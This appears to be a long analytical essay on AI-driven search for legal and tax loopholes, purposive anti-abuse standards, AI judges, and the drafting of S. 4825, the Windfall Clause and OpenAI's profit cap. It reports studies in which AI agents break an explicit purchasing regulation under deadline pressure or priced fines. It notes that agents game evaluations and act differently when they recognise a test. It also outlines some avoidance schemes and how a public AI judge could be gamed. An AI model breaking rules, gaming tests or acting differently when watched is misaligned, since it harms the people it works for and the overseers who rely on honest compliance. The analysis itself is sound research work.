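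This is some of the most direct evidence on purposive standards and AI search, although it concerns only one strategy, which no court has tested. The model found a way around a detailed rule that Congress wrote for almost exactly this situation, but the strategy would probably still fail under a general doctrine. Weisbach's argument for anti-abuse standards predicts this result.

Even so, Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that taxpayers often use strategies that are arguable enough to avoid penalties but would fail in court, hoping that nobody will examine them.

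Some strategies also survive the purposive test. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) describes the case of Summa Holdings, whose owners combined two tax breaks. One exempted certain companies that collect commissions on exports, and the other let retirement accounts grow tax-free. The owners had their retirement accounts own such a company, so the commissions went into the accounts untaxed. A federal appeals court allowed this because Congress had deliberately enacted both provisions. An AI system could find more such combinations of intended tax breaks, and a general standard might not stop them.

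### Testing a bill before it passes

Van Durme and colleagues proposed that governments run the search first. A congressional aide would upload a draft tax bill to a program called Shelter Check, which would look for ways to combine it with existing law. Tax officials could do the same with a draft ruling, and judges with a draft opinion.

Their best example is a ruling that looked bad for taxpayers. In 1974 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that when a company issued new shares of its own to buy shares in another company, the cost of the shares it bought was zero for tax purposes. A low cost normally means more tax, because it increases the gain on a later sale. But another rule taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought US property with untaxed profits, and it valued that property at cost. The accounting firm PwC later noticed that a cost of zero meant no tax under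 this rule, and marketed a way to bring foreign cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

Checking a new text for loopholes is far quicker than searching all existing law. If there are 100,000 legal texts and every loophole combines two of them, checking a new bill takes 100,000 comparisons, while searching everything takes about five billion. But if a loophole combines the bill with two existing texts, as many real shelters might, checking the bill alone also takes about five billion. Any such program would therefore have to estimate which combinations are worth checking.

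SocioHack gives the idea some support. In its drug-patent system, the earliest patches limited how often a manufacturer could delay a cheaper rival by suing, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues call this order a tendency, and they want human experts to check any loophole a model proposes.

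Another method does not rely on a language model's judgment. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated about a dozen laws into computer code and simulated a company with a patent and customers in four countries. The program tried many ways of setting up subsidiaries and licensing the patent among them. Every complete plan earned the same $1.13 billion before tax, but after-tax profits fell into distinct groups with sharp steps between them, a sign that the law treated equivalent structures differently. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions, and further analysis recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used to avoid billions in tax.

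Someone using this test has to decide which arrangements are economically equivalent but doesn't need a list of known loopholes. The same idea could work on a levy on AI revenue. But Fratrič and colleagues had chosen the laws that made a famous scheme possible, so their program had a good chance of finding it. They also found that language models were poor at translating law into code, so people would have to do much of that work.

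In an MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) simulated how the search for loopholes might continue once the tax office responds. One AI agent, the planner, designed partnership transactions to reduce tax without arousing suspicion, while another, the auditor, wrote patterns to detect them. They worked on iBOB, a known scheme that artificially raises the recorded cost of an asset so that selling it produces less taxable gain. The planner kept finding the scheme and discovered more effective versions, the auditor's patterns became more precise, and the advantage swung back and forth. Björkegren and colleagues' simulated designer had a similar problem when it refitted its formula after each round of gaming. A tax office could use a simulation like Bhattacharya's to see which version of a scheme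 is likely to come next, but the thesis gives no reason to expect that the contest would end.

#### What a screening program would flag

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used the language model Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity in 20 much-debated Greek laws. The model flagged 312, most often for vague terms and next most often for leaving details to later ministerial decisions. An ambiguity is not necessarily a loophole, and purposive standards consist of vague terms. A program that treats vagueness as a fault would push drafters to delete words like "abusive" and "genuine", which may be the ones that would defeat a new scheme. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that ambiguity helps legislators who disagree to pass a law, and lets the law adapt to circumstances they did not foresee. A better screening program would have to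 produce a complete plan for getting around the bill, so that a lawyer could judge whether the plan would work.

#### Who else gets the program

Companies can search the same drafts for loopholes. A legislature tests a bill for a few weeks before the vote, but companies' advisers can keep searching the finished law for decades, with better models each year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 strategies, partly for this reason, and gave the full set to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service.

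In 2022 the same researchers proposed that taxpayers should have to report any strategy found with AI, unless the AI tool was available to the general public. They were worried about private programs inside large accounting firms. But their new strategy came from a model that the public could use, so the exemption would have covered it. A reporting duty based on what a strategy does, rather than how it was found, would avoid this problem.

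### Can the same systems recognize a loophole?

If AI systems could reliably recognize abuse, a tax office could check every return and a court could decide cases quickly. The two main studies of AI search also tested how well AI systems recognize abuse, and the results were poor.

Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, and it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative. It did better when a plan openly mentioned legal or ethical issues, but it often missed loopholes that came from unclear procedures or from the way two institutions' rules interact. The model was not an independent judge, though, because it was reviewing its own work and had just been trained to produce these plans.

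In a cleaner test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step in each of their 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked whether it was still "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could at least make a reasonable argument for it. An expert would have answered no every time.

| Model | Broken strategies it called viable (of 36) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 14 |
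| Anthropic Claude 4 | 20 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 | 31 |

When asked whether the strategy was correct, the first three models rejected all 36, but the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models rejected them. Given earlier drafts, the models kept assuming facts that would make the strategies work. A taxpayer's lawyer might make such assumptions on purpose, but a judge must not. Llama 3.3, the model that looked for ambiguities in Greek laws, was by far the worst.

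Both studies also contain much better results for AI judgment. SocioHack's AI grader agreed with people 93 percent of the time, but it only had to decide whether a plan exploited the gap that a known patch closes. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues had a model compare a proposed step with the original, its grades had a correlation of 0.89 with an expert's. When models graded whole strategies without an original for comparison, the correlation fell to between 0.30 and 0.48 for the three stronger models. Models seem good at spotting a copy of a known scheme and much less reliable at judging an unfamiliar one.

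That would suit Britain's GAAR panel. Its members could judge the first case of a marketed scheme, and an AI system could look for other cases of it.

These error rates are probably out of date, since models have improved a lot since 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the broken-strategy test on the leading models of 2026, though doing so would be cheap and useful. The original tests also used tax law, where a strategy either saves money or does not. Judgments about whether someone "genuinely lives" in a country can't be checked against a comparable set of correct answers.

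### Cheap judges and the price of a standard

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computers will give rise to "computable standards and dynamic rules". By Kaplow's arithmetic, AI could keep a standard cheaper than a rule over many more cases. In the earlier residence example, the rule became cheaper overall than the standard after about 46,000 cases. If AI cut the cost of applying the standard from $200 to $10 a case, the rule would become cheaper only after 1.8 million cases. The rule costs $5 a case to apply, so if applying the standard cost that much or less, the standard would always be cheaper overall.

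Speed would also help claimants, who might get a same-day answer from an AI system, with a right of appeal to a person. A company could ask in advance too whether a restructuring would count as abuse, which would address much of Côté's objection about certainty.

One encouraging result from experiments with AI "judges" is that they applied the law more consistently than human judges did. The legal scholar Eric Posner and his collaborators gave AI models cases that human judges had already decided in earlier experiments. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the results, which Posner presented in April 2026. In a war crimes case, the human judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, and the AI was not. In a case about which jurisdiction's law applied, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while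 the AI applied the law correctly every time. Judges in that case who had to apply a rule followed the law somewhat more often than those who had to apply a standard, although the difference may have been due to chance. The AI followed the law under both.

Posner does not conclude that AI should replace judges. Law students also tend to apply the law rigidly, he pointed out, and few people would want them on the bench. He gave three further reasons for doubt:

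- An AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.
- Human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressures, which would be hard to replicate.
- AI learns from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and may leave out the real ones.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that AI should support human judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the more basic objection that even a system that always predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on patterns in legal texts. On this view, a correct prediction is not a legal decision, because it lacks the reasoning that makes a decision valid. This objection is weaker for a first decision that a claimant can appeal than for a final one.

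An AI system that applies the law strictly should also apply a GAAR, just as a textualist judge should, so rigidity need not rule out AI for purposive tests. The difficult part is stating the purpose of the provision that someone has got around. The courts in *Deans Knight* disagreed on that purpose, and none of these experiments tested AI on that task.

Companies could also game a public AI judge. A company with $120 million at stake could submit thousands of versions of a restructuring and use the first one that passed. SocioHack's model learned from only a score after each attempt, and an AI judge's verdicts would provide the same kind of feedback. The standard would then have the problems of a published bright-line rule without its clarity. Governments could limit the number of submissions, charge for them, or reserve the right to overrule the verdicts, but each of these would reduce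 the certainty that made the system attractive.

A human official who misreads a rule harms only the people whose cases they handle, but an AI system used by every benefits office would repeat the error in all of them. The Dutch tax office made this kind of error when it applied one harsh reading of the rules to thousands of families. Separate AI systems may also make the same mistakes. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns that AI agents in different legal roles are likely to use the same few underlying models and therefore share their faults.

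### AI that follows the purpose of the law

All of this assumes that AI systems will search for loopholes and that someone else must stop them. Some legal scholars instead propose building systems that respect the purpose of the law. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that developers can't list in advance how an AI system should behave in every situation, and that lawyers have long had the same problem with contracts and statutes. Lawyers address it partly through standards such as fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interest. Nay wants AI systems to learn from legal materials both these standards and the methods courts use to interpret them. He thinks democratically made law is a more legitimate source of values than the ethical views of AI developers.

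Kolt frames the choice using two old theories of law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, described law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences of being caught. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that in a working legal system many people also accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. An AI system that accepted the law this way might decline to use a loophole even if no penalty applied. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find tricks that people could not understand and so would never notice. Audits and courts can do little about such tricks, which is a strong reason to build restraint into the system.

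Current models are far from this. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. A state regulation on purchases above $1,000 concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across all versions of the basic test, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time.

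When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it added a small chance of a $2,400 fine, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 percent of the time and Gemma 4 only 48 percent. The fine seems to have led some models to treat breaking the rule as an option with a price rather than as forbidden. In a version that only informed the assistant about the regulation and the small fine, an employee's plea about a deadline reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in every model.

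These models broke a rule outright, which is cruder than using a loophole, and most were cheaper models that companies can run themselves. The assistant at least mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of violations, so a supervisor who read the messages could have caught most of them. But a system that drops an explicit rule to meet a deadline is unlikely to protect that rule's unstated purpose. Okamoto and colleagues also found that developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply, so a government that wanted law-abiding systems would have to test them.

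Testing may not be enough, either. Kolt notes that AI agents often game the measures people use to evaluate them and behave differently when they recognize a test. A very capable system might avoid obvious violations and commit ones that people can't detect. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models doesn't list legal compliance among its "hard constraints", and Claude models drafted parts of it. Kolt worries more generally about AI systems that help write the rules they must obey.

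Even a sincere system would need to know whose account of a rule's purpose to follow. When a statute is unclear, agencies issue detailed regulations, courts interpret it and legislators can amend it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* finds that the methods developers use to align AI systems largely lack anything comparable. Each system would have to decide for itself during a conversation, without hearing the other side. It might refuse to help a manufacturer choose a country because of its tax treaty, which the OECD considers acceptable, or treat a poor family's sensible planning around a benefit threshold as abuse.

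Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to building restraint into AI systems. Avoidance is lawful until a court rules otherwise, and a company whose AI adviser won't look for it can use another. Restraint would therefore work best where the company has little choice of system, for instance if a law required the fund's own administrator to use one that a public body had tested.

### The missing comparison

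No published experiment seems to have compared a fixed rule with a purposive clause while an AI system searched for ways around both. SocioHack comes closest, but it did not vary the type of rule, and its patches were specific prohibitions added one at a time. Posner's case compared a rule with a standard, but nobody was trying to get around either.

Researchers could probably adapt SocioHack to test two versions of the invented AI law, both with a $1 billion threshold. One version would get a patch after every exploit, and the other would have a clause canceling any arrangement that defeats the law's purpose. The researchers would give the model each version and compare how much the fund collects after 100 rounds.

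The choice of who judges cases under the clause could decide the result. If the model trained against an AI judge's verdicts, it might learn to write persuasive excuses, so the researchers would need people, or an AI judge the model had never encountered, to make the final decisions. They would also need to include honest restructurings among the plans being judged. Otherwise, a judge who struck down every unusual plan would stop every loophole and appear to be perfect.

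## Drafting for an AI-era economy: three texts put to the test

Until someone runs that experiment, a rougher test is to read real texts the way a company's adviser would. Three texts try to do roughly what the invented AI law does: a bill in the US Senate, a contract that researchers hoped AI companies would sign, and a limit that OpenAI set on its investors' returns and later removed.

### A tax that companies pay in shares

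Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on June 18, 2026. The bill would require each AI company above a certain size to issue enough new shares to the US Treasury to give it half the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. A public fund would hold the Treasury's shares, a seven-member commission would vote them, and Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year.

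Others have proposed broadly similar ideas. The bill's findings cite OpenAI's call for a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic's for a sovereign wealth fund, but neither company offered to give up half its shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that President Trump had reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry, but that nobody had published details by July.

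Collecting shares defeats some familiar tax planning. A company can shrink its taxable profit by moving it to Ireland or by spending it on buildings it doesn't need, but the Treasury would still own half of the company, including the buildings. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay on a global AI dividend, Yelizarova prefers equity to profit-sharing pledges for this reason, but warns that governments would have to act early and guess correctly which companies will end up with the gains.

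### Which companies pay

A company is covered if its AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. An AI business is one whose activities are "related to" any of these:

- developing, distributing or selling an AI model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train;
- data centers that run AI "at scale", or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have very dense or liquid-cooled equipment;
- chips and other hardware for such data centers or models;
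- advanced robots.

This list deals with one of the failures that Growiec and his co-authors' model predicts. If income shifts from AI software to the owners of machines, the tax already covers the machines. The supporting clauses in the bill block several kinds of avoidance and leave others open:

| Clause | What it blocks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under common control count as one | Splitting into subsidiaries that each earn less than $200 million | Separate companies with many small shareholders in common |
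| The Treasury adjusts the 10²⁵ figure every year | Training methods that need less computing | Selling products built on someone else's model |
| Data centers that run AI "at scale" count at any size | Building many 19-megawatt sites | Disputes about what "at scale" means |
| A foreign company that takes over an American AI company can count as American | Moving the headquarters on paper | Starting abroad, or moving much of the real business there |
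| Large business customers report their AI purchases | Hiding those sales | Sales to consumers and smaller businesses |
| Later share issues, including employees' shares, trigger more tax | Diluting the Treasury's half | Loans that entitle the lender to most of the profit |

The last gap is one Matco used in *Deans Knight*, where a loan note gave it most of the financial value but few of the votes. The American treaty rules close a similar gap with a base-erosion test, but the bill has no equivalent.

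The threshold also creates a large jump. If a robotics company with $199 million in sales is worth $4 billion, its next $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid much smaller burdens that start at 50.

#### Deciding what goes into the AI company

Many of the largest AI developers also run other businesses, such as advertising or online shopping. The bill would give them 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI business, and the tax would then fall only on the company that holds the AI business. The Federal Trade Commission would have to require the separation, but the bill gives it no standard for judging the terms.

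Suppose a company owns an AI laboratory and an advertising business. On an adviser's suggestion, the laboratory grants the advertising business a permanent license to all its models for a token fee. The company then separates the two and gives its existing shareholders the shares in both. The Treasury receives half of a laboratory that earns little, while the existing shareholders keep all of an advertising business that earns a great deal from AI. CertainTeed's division worked the same way, except that it separated debts from assets.

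The Treasury might argue that the advertising business is "related to" AI services, but under a reading that broad, the tax would also apply to a builder who pours concrete for data centers.

#### Would the penalty deter anyone?

A company that underpays would owe shares as if the rate were 60 percent instead of 50. Owners who pay in full keep half of the company. If they try to avoid the tax, they keep all of it when the scheme works and 40 percent when it fails. With *p* again standing for the chance that the authority finds and defeats the scheme, avoidance pays when

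(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × 40 > 50

This means *p* is below 83 percent. Canada's government had won 52 percent of its GAAR cases by 2013. At that rate, the owners would keep about 69 percent of the company on average.

On a harsher reading, the clause adds the 60 percent amount, minus whatever the company has already remitted, to the tax itself. A company with 100 shares that remitted nothing would owe the 100 new shares due as tax plus another 150. Its owners would be left with 29 percent, and avoidance would no longer be profitable once *p* passed 70 percent. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a court might well choose the milder reading.

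The penalty for not filing a return is too small. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes a $1 million penalty for failing to remit the tax, but the bill's wording applies it to failing to file. The $1 million penalty replaces the ordinary one, which can reach 25 percent of the tax. For a company worth $100 billion, the tax is about $50 billion, so the bill would cut the maximum filing penalty from about $12.5 billion to $1 million.

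#### The economic substance statute doesn't reach it

S. 4825 contains no test of purpose. The US already has one in section 7701(o), but the economic substance doctrine, as defined there, covers only tax benefits under subtitle A of the tax code, which contains the income tax. The bill puts its tax in subtitle D, with the excise taxes, so the test wouldn't apply. The automatic penalty that the Tax Court upheld in *Patel* wouldn't apply either, because it relies on the same definition.

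The government could still ask courts to apply the older doctrines that judges developed themselves, such as the one in Gregory's case. But the company would have a good argument that Congress left the gap on purpose, because Congress would have written 38 pages of detailed rules, placed the tax outside its own anti-abuse statute and added nothing in that statute's place. Justice Côté reached that conclusion about a similar gap in *Alta Energy*.

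One added sentence could extend section 7701(o) to the new tax, but the section would suit it poorly. The permanent license in the example above moves value from one company to another, so it does change their economic positions. It is abusive because of who ends up with the value, which a test of economic substance doesn't measure.

### Who the American people are

The bill's payer clauses take up many pages, but it describes the recipients in one sentence. Congress is to use the money for "direct payments to the American people" and to ensure a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", in whatever manner it later decides. These groups differ, since an American living in Paris belongs only to the first and a Canadian living in Ohio only to the second.

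The bill doesn't entitle anyone in either group to a payment. It only authorizes Congress to appropriate the money, so each year's payment would need a new vote, as Alaska's dividend does. That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's own findings.

There may also be little cash to pay out. Under the bill, no distribution can require the fund to sell its shares, which leaves dividends as the main source of money. Suppose the fund's shares are worth $5 trillion. Five percent of that is $250 billion, or about $735 for each of 340 million people. But fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out half a percent of their value, there would be $25 billion, or about $74 each. This would be a form of hollowing, but it wouldn't require bad faith, since growing companies normally reinvest their profits.

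The commission could use its votes to press for dividends, but paying the beneficiaries is not among its goals, which are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives reason to worry about that omission. A commission that pursued these five goals diligently might keep finding uses for the money that serve them better than sending it to people.

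### The Windfall Clause

A voluntary contract avoids the need for a majority in Congress. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies bind themselves to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Their illustrative rates depend on how large a company's yearly profit is compared with the output of the whole world:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion given away |
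|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. The company gives nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion.

This is better drafted than the $200 million line in two respects. Each rate applies only to its own slice, so a company never loses money by earning a little more. The thresholds grow with the world economy, so an AI boom can't make them obsolete. Small payments also begin well before the large ones. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted this partly for legal reasons, since a company that has been paying for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

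The weakness is that everything depends on reported profit. Yelizarova objects that profits are "pliable", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest them, and can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues considered three ways out and proposed an answer to each:

- A company could book the profit in a subsidiary or a parent. The contract can bind the parent and count the whole group's profits together.
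- It could pay the profit to shareholders first. Company law allows dividends only from what remains after debts, and the windfall payment is a debt.
- It could sell its technology to a company that never signed. The price would itself count as profit, so a sale at full value gains the shareholders nothing.

The third answer assumes that both sides know what the technology is worth. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the contract under English law, considers a company that sells or licenses its technology for a lump sum before the windfall arrives. That price might be well under 1 percent of world output, and the buyer would owe nothing.

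#### A contest of budgets

The AI researcher Jan Leike raised a more general objection in a 2020 critique, which a colleague later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. The drafters must write the contract long before any windfall, and on a small budget. The company will look for a way out only once the money has arrived, when it can spend a great deal. Leike imagines a company with yearly profits of $11 trillion that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers, a million times even a $10 million drafting budget. He could find nothing close to that ratio in legal history. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two defendants who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

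The $10 trillion figure is too high under O'Keefe and colleagues' own rates. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $11 trillion owes about $2.3 trillion, and it would be irrational to spend more than that to avoid paying. A reply to the critique adds that legal spending has diminishing returns, since at some point the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. The ratio is therefore smaller, but the imbalance remains. AI makes it worse in one way, because the company that earns the windfall would presumably own the best system for finding loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the other side access to any AI that would provide an advantage in court.

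#### Breaking the contract may be cheaper than keeping it

The company might be able to break the contract cheaply instead of finding a loophole. Under English law, a party that breaks a contract normally pays damages for losses that both sides could foresee as not unlikely, and judges disregard losses that are "remote speculation". If the company broke the contract a few years before its windfall, a judge might put the chance of a windfall close to zero and award almost nothing.

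A court can sometimes order a party to perform its contract instead of paying damages. But English judges won't normally do this to enforce a promise to pay money when damages would be adequate, to enforce a pure gift, or where it would make the party break another contract with a good-faith buyer. So a company about to receive a windfall can choose between paying for certain and taking a modest chance of having to pay the same amount later. The student concludes that it will usually prefer to break the contract.

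One of the suggested repairs is a promise to issue a special class of shares instead of paying money. English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about American law, where courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities. They don't claim to have closed every gap, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause at all.

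#### Somebody with enough at stake to sue

In O'Keefe and colleagues' design, the company signs the contract with a "distributor", an organization that would receive the money and spend it for the public. This is sensible because the distributor would lose the whole sum if the company failed to pay, $488 billion in their example, and so would have a strong reason to sue. If the company instead owed the money directly to 8 billion people, each would lose $61, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover that.

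But then somebody has to watch the distributor. In the US, usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and they have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The charity's founding document would give a named outsider, a "contract plaintiff", the right to inspect the charity's work and take it to court. As far as the published record shows, no leading AI company has signed a windfall clause, so the clause remains a proposal, although OpenAI did put a simpler version into practice.

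### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. The limit for later investors would probably be lower (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

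OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and, in the same announcement, reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", so the number was less of a bright line than it looked. According to 2023 press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, the cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become 619 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty, and the cap would apply to fewer and fewer outcomes.

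In May 2025 Fortune reported that a planned restructuring would remove the cap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new structure would be easier to understand and would make it easier to raise capital. In October the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated social purpose as well as profit. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake, about 26 percent of the company, at about $130 billion.

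Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how large OpenAI eventually becomes. Suppose that all the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. (The real total isn't public.) The nonprofit would have received everything above that under the old terms, and it receives 26 percent of everything under the new ones:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
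|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. They also give it extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. Humanity's representative therefore gets more money in ordinary outcomes but much less in the extreme one for which OpenAI designed the cap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. OpenAI could answer that the cap was worth nothing unless investors kept funding the company, and that those investors wanted it removed.

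### Who speaks for all of humanity?

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the state attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore describes Attorney General Kathy Jennings as representing "all of humanity", although she was elected only by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

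OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. Jennings hired financial advisers and spent a year on the review. As conditions for not objecting, she obtained commitments that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors, that directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety, and that a safety committee could stop the release of a model. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business.

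Neither the list of conditions nor OpenAI's agreement with California (California Department of Justice, 2025) mentions the profit cap. Jennings wanted the nonprofit to receive fair financial treatment, and Bonta's agreement relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable. But a fair price today isn't the same as a claim on nearly all profit above a cap. The attorneys general appear to have bargained hard over control and safety, while the profit cap, the only term that set out what humanity would receive, disappeared.

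California's agreement also leaves the beneficiaries themselves little power to act. It recognizes that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", but it applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general. A court in San Francisco will hear their disputes, and they can end the agreement by mutual consent. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares that its board may give up. California is entitled to 21 days' notice of a change of control.

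The best-known lawsuit over the restructuring came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI money in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she allowed some of the claims to go to a jury. Musk could get that far because he had given money. He also owned a competing AI company, and such conflicts of interest are fairly typical when enforcement is left to whoever has both a right and a reason to sue.

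An ordinary member of humanity would have had little chance in court. US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury of their own, and a grievance that everyone on earth shares equally usually doesn't count. Members of a large class can still sue if each has a claim of their own. Tens of millions of Americans are entitled to Social Security, and any of them can sue over a missing payment because each is entitled to a definite sum. A mission to benefit humanity doesn't entitle any particular person to anything.

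### Redrafting the payment clause

The evidence from other fields favors a simple, inclusive line for recipients and a test of purpose for payers. S. 4825 does roughly the reverse, with precise lines for payers and a vague phrase for recipients. Here is an invented replacement for its sentence on payments, which would leave the bill's thresholds in place:

> (a) This Act exists to give everyone who lives in the United States an equal share of the wealth that companies gain by building, running or supplying advanced AI.
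>
> (b) Each year the Fund must pay 5 percent of its average value, in equal shares, to all human beings who lived in the United States that year. Anyone who appears in one of the listed public records qualifies, unless the Fund proves to an independent judge that they lived elsewhere. The Fund must pay them until it proves this, and may recover only what it paid in error.
>
> (c) If one of the main purposes of an arrangement is to reduce what a company owes under this Act, and the arrangement defeats the aim in (a), the company owes what it would have owed without the arrangement. The company must prove the arrangement's purposes, and the Treasury must prove that the arrangement defeats the aim. No threshold in this Act limits this paragraph, and nobody may apply this paragraph to a person who claims a payment.
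>
> (d) Anyone whom the Fund fails to pay may sue for the money. Nobody can sell or sign away a future payment.

The public records in (b) might be tax returns, school enrollments, driver's licenses and health insurance rolls. Like the presumptions of employment in California and Europe, the presumption requires the side that has lawyers to disprove the claim. The sentence about thresholds in (c) is meant to answer Côté. The ban on selling future payments has a precedent in employment law, and Yelizarova describes what can happen without such a ban. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, many people sold them cheaply for cash, and the buyers became oligarchs.

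### Attacking the payers' side

Paragraph (c) should defeat the permanent license. The company would have to explain why its laboratory licensed its models for a token fee just before the Treasury acquired half of it, and the Treasury could easily show that this keeps AI wealth from the public. Splitting into companies with the same scattered shareholders should fail for the same reason.

A purposive standard does much less about a company that the definition never covered. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model, rents computers and earns $5 billion a year from an AI accountant. If a court decides that it isn't developing, distributing or selling a model, the start-up owes nothing. It hasn't arranged anything to avoid tax, so the court has no earlier tax position to restore. The standard can counter avoidance, but it can't correct a flawed definition, so legislators would have to amend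 it.

The case of the phone maker that gives away its AI assistant and charges more for its phones is still difficult. The stated aim supports the Treasury, because it refers to wealth that companies gain by supplying AI, however they charge for it. But the company will have market research showing that customers prefer free assistants. The judge would also know that a ruling against the company would hand half of its AI business to the government. In a borderline case with such a large consequence, many judges would probably find for the company.

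For that reason, a purpose test works better with a gradual charge. The Treasury's share could rise steadily from zero at $200 million in AI revenue to 50 percent at $2 billion, so that a company with $1.1 billion would owe 25 percent. Companies would have less reason to stay small, and losing a close case in court would cost less.

The redraft also leaves the penalty too weak. If the government wins 52 percent of the time, it would have to take about 96 percent of a company that loses to deter avoidance. No legislature is likely to enact that, and few courts would tolerate it. Otherwise, the government would have to win 83 percent of contested cases. That is possible if it examines every large company each year and has a clear statement of purpose to argue from, but nobody has shown that a government can win that often against the best-advised companies in the world.

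Smaller companies have a fair complaint too. A robotics firm with $210 million in sales may have no tax department, and under paragraph (c) it would be unsure whether an ordinary reorganization was safe. Advance rulings would help, though large companies might use them to test one structure after another.

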